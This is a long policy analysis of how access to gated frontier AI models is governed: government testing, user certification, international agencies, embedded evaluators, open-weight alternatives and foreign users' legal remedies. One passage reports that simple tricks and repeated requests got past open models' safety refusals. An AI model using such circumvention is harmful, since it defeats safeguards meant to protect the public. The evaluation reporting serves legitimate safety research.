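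CEPS acknowledges that a laboratory would not solve the problem of downloadable models. Italy banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still download its weights. The EU has far more influence over Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their best models on their own servers and want European customers, than over anonymous copies of a downloaded model.

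The evidence suggests that regulation may have contributed to the delay in European access but was probably not the main cause. Weakening the Act would not have removed American objections or given the AI Office more testers.

### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power like Article 92. Ilves notes that the institute has its own secure testing processes and close ties to the United States. In 2024 the British and American governments agreed to share testing methods and exchange staff.

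This approach worked well in the spring of 2026. The institute tested Mythos Preview while the European Commission was still asking for access. CMS reports that the institute used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and became the first model to finish all 32, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Every government could use this evidence, including those without access to the model.

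The arrangement broke down in September. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. People in Britain feared that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

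The restriction on access to Mythos 5.1 first looked like Anthropic's own decision, but later reports pointed to the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report citing the Telegraph, says the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls this an order and says it led Anthropic to restrict access. The difference matters because Anthropic could lawfully have ignored a request, though after the June suspension it had good reason to hesitate before refusing one.

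On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and companies could again give the institute early access, after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately.

The institute had lost its access without any known failure on its part. It had no published rule to cite, no right to a reason and no court to turn to, even though it was probably the foreign tester that American companies trusted most. Its main remedy was to have a minister lobby Washington. An agency from a smaller country, or one on worse terms with the White House, might have waited much longer than a month.

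A British version of the AI Act would have helped only in part. The EU's testing power clearly covers models on its market, but the American request concerned unreleased models. Britain had already gained access through goodwill, and earlier than EU law clearly guarantees to anyone. But a legal right would have let Britain demand access to the model once it was on sale there, and made refusal costly for the company.

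Narayan has since announced plans to make operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. This could help the government learn about attacks sooner, but the plans as reported do not give the institute a right to test models.

### Letting national agencies nominate users

A government can learn what a model can do by testing it, but hospitals and power companies also need to use the model. One proposal is that national cybersecurity agencies nominate the organisations an operator should give access to.

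Under such a scheme, Portugal's cybersecurity agency would send Anthropic or OpenAI a list of the organisations whose failure would do the most harm in Portugal. It could start from the lists of essential and important organisations, including many hospitals, that the EU's NIS2 directive already requires member states to keep. It could then add, for example, a software supplier that dozens of clinics depend on but that would be too small for Glasswing.

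The agency could also confirm an applicant's identity, so the hospital would not have to send as much sensitive information to a foreign company. If the operator refused a nominee, it could explain why to the agency in confidence. An organisation left off the list could complain to the agency and, if necessary, challenge its decision in a Portuguese court.

Agencies can choose badly too. They may favour state-owned or politically connected firms. They also vary in skill and in what they want from the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also spies on foreign networks. Operators would have to decide which governments to trust, and their home state would want to check the agencies' choices against its own intelligence. US officials, for instance, would probably not have relied on South Korea's assurances about its telecommunications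 firm.

Places may also be scarce, as they were in the first months of Glasswing. An operator could give each country a quota, but it would have to choose how to set it. Large countries would prefer quotas based on population, while a small country with many banks or data centres would prefer quotas based on the number of critical systems.

For nominations to have much effect, operators would have to commit to admitting every nominee that meets published criteria, or to giving the agency a reason for refusal within a few days. Otherwise a nomination would strengthen the hospital's application, but the company could still refuse it without explanation.

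## The case for a shared or independent administrator

A nomination from Portugal's cybersecurity agency would help only Portuguese organisations, and an American company would still make the decision. Some people would rather leave the decision to an administrator that neither sells a model nor belongs to one state, because companies have customers and competitors to consider and governments put their own hospitals and banks first. Such an administrator could apply the same test to a hospital in Lisbon, Nairobi or Kansas, and hear a complaint from any of them. It could also notice an impostor who applies to one company after another, which a single company can't easily do.

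No shared or independent administrator is known to run access to a gated model today. Nobody has fully worked out the four main designs for this purpose, so parts of this table show the most likely arrangement rather than a published plan.

| Design | Who admits users | Who pays | Who hears appeals | What restrains the home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Each company, using shared criteria | The companies | The company, unless the standard requires an outside reviewer | Public rules that make exceptions visible |
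| Independent certifier | The certifier, though a company can suspend users | Applicants, or a levy on companies | A panel separate from the assessors | Contracts, until a legal order overrides them |
| Club of allied governments | Member governments | Member governments | National agencies and courts | Pressure from other members |
| International agency | National bodies that the agency supervises | Member states | The agency or a tribunal | A treaty, and possibly a copy of the model abroad |

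### Common published standards

The least ambitious design leaves each company in charge but has them all follow the same rules. RUSI wants companies, evaluators and governments to agree on what each level of access includes, what triggers a review and what an organisation must show to count as trusted. The rules would draw on old principles of computer security, such as giving users only the abilities they need, for a limited time, and collecting as little data about them as possible. The Portuguese hospital might get permission to test its own patient monitors for three months without first sending an American company a detailed account of the hospital's weak points.

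RUSI also argues that common rules would help companies resist governments. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each dealt with Washington separately, and Anthropic, already in dispute with the Pentagon, was in a poor position to refuse anything. If every company followed one standard, officials who wanted an exception would have to justify it. This might have helped OpenAI when officials asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, but it would have done little against Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which was a binding order.

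It is unclear who would write the standard. RUSI suggests several venues, including the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) and the international network of government testing institutes, but concedes that none of them is yet responsible for the question of government access. The Forum's members sell the models, so rules they wrote alone might suit them better than smaller rivals. Competition law also limits how far competitors can agree on which customers to refuse. Because standards bodies work slowly, RUSI would start with minimum disclosure rules and leave formal standards for later.

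With a common standard, the hospital would at least know what evidence to send. But if the company misapplied the standard, the hospital would still have to complain to the company.

### Certifying a user once for many companies

A testing firm in Nairobi now has to prove itself separately to Anthropic and OpenAI, and one may accept it after the other has refused. An independent certifier would check an applicant's identity, ownership and competence once, and every participating company would give certificate holders the matching tier of access.

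The certifier could not manage access alone, because only the company running the model sees what users do with it. A sensible division of duties would let the company suspend a user immediately and let the certifier's appeal panel make the final decision on whether the suspension stands.

A single certificate also makes mistakes more harmful. A wrongly refused applicant would lose access to every company's models, and a criminal with a stolen certificate could try them all. The appeal panel would therefore need to work quickly and have no part in the original assessments.

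The certifier also needs funding from a source that can't use it to buy favourable decisions. To address a similar problem among outside auditors who check AI companies' safety, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and observe waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress funded that board through a compulsory fee, so a company unhappy with an inspection could not stop paying. A levy on AI operators would work the same way. Charging applicants would be simpler, but a fee high enough to pay for careful checks would keep out small clinics.

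The EU already has a comparable system for research data. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers studying risks such as disinformation can apply to a regulator for unpublished data from the largest online platforms. A researcher in Lisbon can apply through the Portuguese regulator, which gives a first opinion. The regulator in the EU country where the platform has its main European office, often Ireland, then decides whether the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

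If the regulator approves a request, the platform must provide the data. It can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. So a platform can't reserve its data for researchers who are likely to report favorable findings.

The system depends on powers that a private certifier would lack. The platforms have European offices, and the EU can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The system is also slow, as regulators have up to 80 working days to decide on an application. A research project can tolerate that wait, but it is too long for a hospital under attack. A certifier for cyber defenders would therefore have to approve most organisations in advance and issue temporary certificates in emergencies.

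### A club of allied governments

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models. He seems to have meant allied countries, whereas the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 are organisations. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, objected that Washington could then grant or remove access at will, and that allies would scramble for a place on the list. RUSI reports that the summit meeting between political leaders and AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

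As reported, the proposal left the United States in control of membership, whereas the members of a true club would set the rules together. The closest working example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly all EU countries, but not China. South Africa is the only African member, so an AI club with similar membership might not help the firm in Nairobi.

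Wassenaar's members agree on lists of items to control, but each member puts the lists into its own law and decides on its own licences. Members share information about refusals. For the more sensitive civilian items, a member that approves a sale much like one that another member refused in the past three years must tell the others, but it can still go ahead. Wassenaar has no appeals body, so a buyer who wants to contest a refusal has to use whatever procedure the exporting country offers.

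The arrangement has also had trouble with hacking tools. In 2013 its members agreed to control certain "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered information they needed to share to fix flaws. The members took until 2017 to add exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, whereas OpenAI now replaces its cyber models within months. Any member can also block a change to the lists, and since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several other members have adopted new controls outside the arrangement.

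A smaller club of close allies could move faster, but to protect users it would need to do more than the Wassenaar Arrangement, which helps governments coordinate what they restrict and has never obliged a member to supply anyone. An AI club with the same rules would have left the Commerce Department free to send its June letter. Its members would have to promise not to cut off one another's approved organisations without notice, evidence and a chance to object.

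### An international agency

The most ambitious design is an agency open to all countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert material to weapons. Belfield's agency would likewise promote research and access while monitoring whether states regulate their AI developers properly. States that failed its checks could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in chipmaking can be done by only one to three companies in the world.

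Belfield's plan is mainly about the training of powerful models and gives little or no attention to individual users. An agency could still help them by accrediting national bodies such as Portugal's cybersecurity agency, requiring operators to accept those bodies' nominees, and hearing appeals from organisations that a national body had unfairly left out.

The threat to withhold chips works poorly against the United States, where the main operators of gated models are based, because American companies design most of the leading chips. Taiwanese factories make these chips with Dutch machines, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage in theory. But Taiwan is unlikely to use it because it depends on American military support.

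Nuclear fuel offers a more direct precedent for protecting users. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which suppliers can't take back. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy fuel from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions, which include inspections.

To hold a comparable reserve of AI, an agency would need a copy of a model's weights on computers outside the home state. It could then keep serving approved hospitals after an order like the one in June. But the US government would first have to let the weights leave the country, and it could never be sure of getting every copy back. The agency's computers would also be a target for capable spy services. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and by then today's gated models will be obsolete.

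### What embedded evaluators may inspect and publish

Some independent oversight of AI companies already exists. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

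These terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

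A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A foreign parliament therefore has to trust METR's judgement on evidence it can't see.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued before the arrangement began that METR could not be a real check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's willingness to publish a disagreement is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic can still revoke its authority. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

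A safety evaluator with more authority would still be doing a different job from an access administrator. METR uses evidence from inside the company to examine whether its models and practices endanger people in general. An access administrator has to decide whether one hospital should get a model, and much of the evidence about that hospital is in Portugal. Their conclusions can also conflict. An evaluator who found a serious flaw might rightly recommend withdrawing a model that the hospital needed that week, and nobody in the evaluation would be responsible for finding the hospital an alternative.

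Embedded evaluators could still make access fairer by checking whether the company followed its own criteria in a random sample of refused applications, and by publishing refusal rates by country. METR's two November reports covered AI research and its risks, not applicants. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. That proposal would be a good place to add such checks.

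### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists nine companies and nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions. Both lists include Anthropic and OpenAI but not the United States.

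The signers call for AI that is "widely available to all" but make no commitment about who may use a restricted model. They agree to build a common framework for testing models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. They set no criteria for approving users and don't promise reasons or an appeal to anyone refused access. They rely on "competent national authorities" to oversee safety standards and create no international administrator.

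Developers promise to have ways to restrict, pause or shut down models under their control, which could even make sudden cut-offs more common. This is a reasonable safety measure, but the declaration has no provision for warning or helping users abroad when a developer cuts them off. Governments also recognise the need for clearer legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. A hospital harmed by losing access to a model might try to argue that this covers its case, though the drafters were evidently thinking of harm that AI systems cause.

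*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The declaration also makes no commitment on access, so there is nothing to enforce in that area. Its common testing framework could still be useful later, because companies and governments that agree on how dangerous a model is will find it easier to agree on who should have it.

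### When the home state says no

None of these administrators could make Anthropic serve a customer after the US government had forbidden it. Even with an independent certificate for Fable 5, the Portuguese hospital would have lost access on the night of 12 June along with everyone else.

This is a serious limit, but many refusals have nothing to do with a government order. An outside panel could correct a company's mistakes or favouritism if the company had agreed by contract to obey it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend building outside control in steps, first through publication, which one company can do alone, then through contracts, and finally through law. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement before it became law. They are writing about the power to stop dangerous AI, but the same steps would suit access. A company could begin by publishing how many applicants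 it refuses and why, and later let a panel overturn its refusals.

A contract could help a little even against a government. It could require the company to tell the panel when a refusal came from officials, unless the law forbade disclosure, and to challenge doubtful orders in court. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A court challenge would make the government defend its order, though users might still be cut off while the case continued.

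Only the home state can go further, by making binding commitments. The United States could agree to show its evidence to an international panel in confidence and to exempt certified hospitals from blanket orders. It has some reason to agree, since RUSI warns that sudden cut-offs push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. But it would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for the June order. In trade disputes, the United States has long argued that only the country itself can judge what its security requires.

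## The case for not depending on a foreign company's permission

Even with an independent administrator, the hospital in Portugal could lose its AI model overnight if the US government ordered the operator to withdraw it. Some people conclude that organisations doing essential work should not rely on such a model at all. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* drew this lesson from the June suspension: "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch."

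A hospital that uses a foreign company's model to defend its network may lose access without warning, and a contract offers limited protection against a government order. The hospital can't stop defending its network while it appeals to the company or a foreign government. If it runs a copy of the model's weights on its own computers, it doesn't need anyone's approval to keep using the model.

A private copy also can't be changed or retired by the developer and sends no data back to it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July report by Britain's AI Security Institute. So the hospital's questions about its own weak points would stay in the building.

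This is a good argument for having a fallback, but a weaker one for giving up foreign models altogether. The hospital could normally use the best American model available to it and keep an open-weight model ready in case it loses access.

### Three remedies and what each leaves in place

Calls for "sovereign AI" can mean using open-weight models, building national ones, or signing contracts with several suppliers. These remove different kinds of dependence.

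| Remedy | What the user no longer depends on | Chips and cloud | Updates | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The developer's permission to keep using a copy | Needs suitable chips or a rented server | The developer may not publish the next version | Someone must install, secure and maintain it |
| National model | A foreign developer, for this version and later ones | Usually needs foreign chips | A domestic developer decides | The country needs its own researchers and engineers |
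| Several suppliers | Any single company | Each supplier's chips and servers | Each supplier decides | Staff must test the alternatives and be ready to switch |

The US government can still restrict an open-weight model if it runs on an American company's servers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Under such a rule, a hospital that rented one of these servers in Lisbon could have lost access to its Chinese model.

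Owning the hardware avoids this, but few hospitals have the specialised chips that the largest models need. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud centres with such chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of these chips. Smaller open models can run on ordinary servers, but they are less capable. Depending on foreign chips is at least slower to cause harm than depending on a foreign service, because a government ban on new sales does not stop the chips a hospital already owns from working.

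Portugal's health service could run one copy of a model for many hospitals, so they wouldn't each have to hire specialists. The health service would then control access, but a hospital it refused could complain to a Portuguese authority or court.

Contracts with several suppliers would have worked well in June. OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones stayed online, so a business whose software could switch between them lost little. If Washington restricts every American developer at once, such contracts help only if one supplier is based elsewhere. To use gated cyber models in an emergency, the hospital would also need each operator's approval beforehand.

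In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting says that domestic hosting, open-weight models and the ability to change suppliers can give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Foreign companies would still control the most capable models. Operational sovereignty may be enough for a hospital, but a government that wants a say in how the best models develop needs more.

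### How far open-weight models trail

The value of open-weight models as a fallback depends on how close they come to the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI compared the two using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. An earlier study by the group found a gap of about three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

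The real gap is probably larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Epoch AI also leaves out models without enough public scores, and companies hold back some of the best closed models.

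On cyber tasks, AISI found in July that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

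The latest estimate, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because the two studies used different tests. It is the best current figure for cyber work, and the best for general ability is four to six months.

A security team that relies on a model's general score may overestimate the model's cyber ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored well overall in July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

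A tool that arrives six or seven months late is still useful to the hospital. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build a complete attack tool by itself. Z.ai published the model's weights less than four months after Anthropic predicted that such rivals would take 6 to 12 months to appear. A hospital too small for Project Glasswing in the spring could therefore get help checking its patient monitors by autumn, if it had somewhere to run the model.

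### What governments announced and what they bought

The EU and Britain announced their main sovereignty plans before 12 June, so the suspension did not cause them. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that the Commission acted because Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

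The package includes two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the first is a framework for strengthening Europe's cloud and AI industry and needs the agreement of both Parliament and the member governments. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the sums in the package are targets for money the EU hopes to mobilise, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors. Open-source technology, which could help a hospital much sooner than a new chip factory could, would get €2 billion over seven years.

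Britain published a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan on 8 June. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million of this for a national supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. The University of Bristol expects the machine to start operating in 2030. The "AI sovereignty plan" reported in the press in September is the same £1.1 billion.

The British company Cosine announced a national model, Lumen Sovereign, on the same day in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that 11 organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding to help design it. The memoranda are statements of intent, and none of the organisations had committed to buying the model. Cosine aimed to have it in use by the end of 2026, so outsiders may soon be able to compare it with existing open models.

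Since then, British spending has gone mostly to smaller projects. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) opened in August. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in the chip designer Fractile. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which took part, has £500 million and invests at most £20 million at a time. Spending on this scale can help young companies grow, but it won't pay for a British rival to Mythos.

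Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the suspension "another wake-up call". British MPs responded by warning that their country might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. That total shows how widespread the ambition is, but it is weak evidence of how many projects have produced a model that anyone uses.

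### Whether users switched to Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a user who wants independence from Washington may well choose one. The claim that the June suspension caused a large switch to Chinese models is much harder to support. The share price the senators cited in August shows only what investors expected.

James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, says in Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* that the American restrictions have "prompted a movement back towards on-prem deployment", meaning organisations are running models on their own premises again. He gives no figures. An organisation that runs a model on its own premises could also choose an American or European one.

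Hugging Face was apparently the company in the senators' letter that turned to a Chinese model after a break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The case shows an open model can be valuable in a crisis, but it isn't evidence about the export order, because the American models' own safeguards caused the problem.

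Even a clear rise in the use of Chinese models after June would be hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out that month and Kimi K3 in July, so customers had new products to try. The lower price of Chinese models was another attraction. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was much less capable.

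Download counts don't show whether users switched either, since one copy may serve a thousand people or sit unused. Cloud companies' monthly usage figures would be better evidence if they compared customers who had relied on Fable 5 with those who had not, but no such comparison appears to be public. Some users probably switched, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

Distrust of foreign technology may not make Europe less dependent on it. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, recalls that Europeans looked for alternatives and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The distrust lasted, but Europe still buys most of its digital technology abroad.

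### Misuse, inherited limits and cost

The most serious objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them after misuse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this argument in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* and adds that developers can't improve the safeguards on published copies.

The safeguards built into these models are weak. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Trump adviser David Sacks and other critics suspect the closed labs of using safety to hold back competitors, and Anthropic benefits from such findings. But AISI, which sells nothing, also met little resistance from the open models it tested, and when a model refused a request, repeating it a few times was enough to get an answer.

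Supporters reply that defenders need these abilities too, and the Hugging Face case bears this out. But that benefit doesn't make the risk reversible. The benefits can easily justify publishing a model that gives attackers little new help. It is much harder to justify publishing a model well ahead of anything attackers already have.

An open model can also carry its maker's limits. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained for that market may avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects even when it runs on a computer in Lisbon. This hardly matters for finding a flaw in a patient monitor, but it would matter for a newspaper or a school. Users can retrain the model to remove refusals, though a subtle slant is harder to notice. Some licences also restrict use. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, while the later Kimi K2.6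 is unrestricted. A developer can sue a user who breaks its licence, but it can't switch off the user's copy.

Money is a more practical obstacle to national models. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives asked the government in September for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, about 18 times the June plan. Even with that money, the resulting model might trail the American ones. Kerry adds that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone.

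A national model can be useful when foreign services stop, even if it isn't the world's best. A country can also start from another developer's open weights and spend its money on adapting and hosting them. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK doesn't need its own ChatGPT* recommends a national open-source laboratory instead of a British copy of the leading chatbots. Building on open weights would cost much less than starting from nothing, but the laboratory would depend on foreign developers continuing to publish good models, and Alibaba, for one, does not always publish its own.

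### Whether restricting access can make people less safe

Some supporters of open weights go further and argue that restrictions can increase the danger. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reasons that people who lose access to a supervised model still want one, so they use it secretly, switch to a provider with weaker rules, or run a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Authorities then see less of what people do with AI, while the risk may fall very little.

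There is evidence that people get around restrictions. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. But an employee who ignores an office ban on chatbots is very different from an attacker trying to get Mythos. To show that an access restriction made people less safe, Gomes would need evidence that users who went elsewhere caused more harm than the restriction prevented.

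In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come so close to the leading ones that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. This was too strong at the time, because the best open model was still months behind on cyber tasks, and a few months can be enough to repair important software. By September the argument was better for Mythos Preview itself, but closed developers had released stronger models.

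Gomes objects to restriction without a supervised alternative, but he doesn't want open models to go unchecked. He proposes letting model weights circulate while chips verify, under international supervision, what people run on them. That could catch some misuse that a developer can no longer see. But if the chips could also block a model from running, the hospital would again need permission, this time from whoever controlled the checks.

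## What users abroad can enforce against the company

Most users can't run a strong model on their own computers, so they depend on whatever rights they have against the company that runs one for them. One user in Lyon might be a consumer who pays for a monthly AI subscription and uses it at home. Another might be a small software firm that has built an American model into its product.

Users abroad could lose access they already have, or be refused access to a gated tier. A user who loses access has a contract, which the company may have broken. A refused applicant has no contract for the access they wanted, though they may have an ordinary account with the company.

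French and EU law let the consumer sue at home, and the firm has some rights too. But the usual result is money or a new decision. A French court is unlikely to restore access to a model that the US government has forbidden the company to provide.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic and OpenAI revise their terms often, and the version in force on the day a customer loses access normally governs the dispute. In the 2025 versions, each company named an Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for customers in the EU. A customer in Lyon therefore has a defendant inside the EU as well as the parent company in California.

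Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes there is a security risk, the customer has broken the usage rules, or the law prohibits the service. The company promises only to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it disclaims liability for any resulting losses. It can also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's business terms likewise allow suspension for security, misuse and legal reasons.

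Both companies limit most of their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the Lyon firm paid €30,000 in a year and lost a €200,000 client because its product stopped working, it could recover at most €30,000, and might recover nothing because most of its loss is profit.

The terms for gated cyber access are even harsher, because they let the company withdraw access largely at its own discretion. A firm that accepts such terms will struggle to show that the company broke them.

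Neither company's standard business terms choose French law or a French court, and Anthropic's send disputes to private arbitration.

### The consumer's claim in Lyon

Consumers are in a much better position on where to sue. The EU's Brussels I Recast regulation determines which country's courts may hear a civil case. When a consumer has a contract with a business that directs its activities to their country, Articles 17 and 18 let them sue where they live, even if the business is based outside the EU. Under Article 19, the original terms can't take that right away, and the parties can normally agree to restrict it only after the dispute has begun.

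A second regulation, Rome I, decides which country's law applies. Article 6 lets a company choose, say, Irish law, but the consumer keeps the protection of any French rule that a contract can't exclude. One of these rules voids any clause that reduces a consumer's right to compensation when the business breaks its obligations, so the liability cap that binds the software firm shouldn't bind the consumer. French law also lets consumers ignore an arbitration clause.

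These rules protect only people acting outside their trade or profession, and many of the individuals who want these tools are professionals. A freelance security tester who applies for cyber access as an individual, for example, probably does not count as a consumer.

If the company stops the whole service, EU rules on digital services entitle the consumer to end the contract and get a refund for the period without service. If the company removes only one model, the consumer has to show that the service no longer matches what the company promised. In June 2026 Anthropic's older models stayed online, so Anthropic could have argued that subscribers still had most of what they paid for. A subscriber who signed up because of an advertisement for Fable 5 would have a stronger case against that argument than one who had never used the model.

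A user can win against a foreign company in a local court and still receive no damages, as a French teacher's case against Facebook shows. In 2011 Facebook closed Frédéric Durand's account after he posted Gustave Courbet's nude painting *L'Origine du monde*. The company argued that only a California court could hear the case, but a Paris appeal court rejected this in 2016. In 2018, seven years after the closure, another Paris court found that Facebook had been wrong to close the account without reasonable notice. It awarded no damages because it saw no proof of harm.

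A consumer who needs an account back quickly can ask a French judge for an urgent provisional order restoring it, with a daily penalty until the company complies. This could work after a mistaken ban. For a small refund, the EU's simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 is cheaper, and the consumer can use it against the Irish subsidiary without a lawyer. A consumer association can also sue on behalf of a group of subscribers, which makes more sense than individual claims when each person has lost a small amount, such as €20.

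### The software firm's weaker contract

The firm can't use Articles 17 to 19, so the forum clause it accepted will usually bind it. If the clause requires arbitration, a French court will normally send the firm there. Arbitration can cost more than a small firm could recover under the cap.

French law gives businesses some protection. A court can disregard a clause in a non-negotiable contract if the clause creates a significant imbalance between the parties, and a company that abruptly ends an established commercial relationship may owe damages for the notice it failed to give. A business customer would first have to persuade the court or arbitrator to apply these rules despite the contract's choice of another law. A customer of six months may also be too new to have an established relationship.

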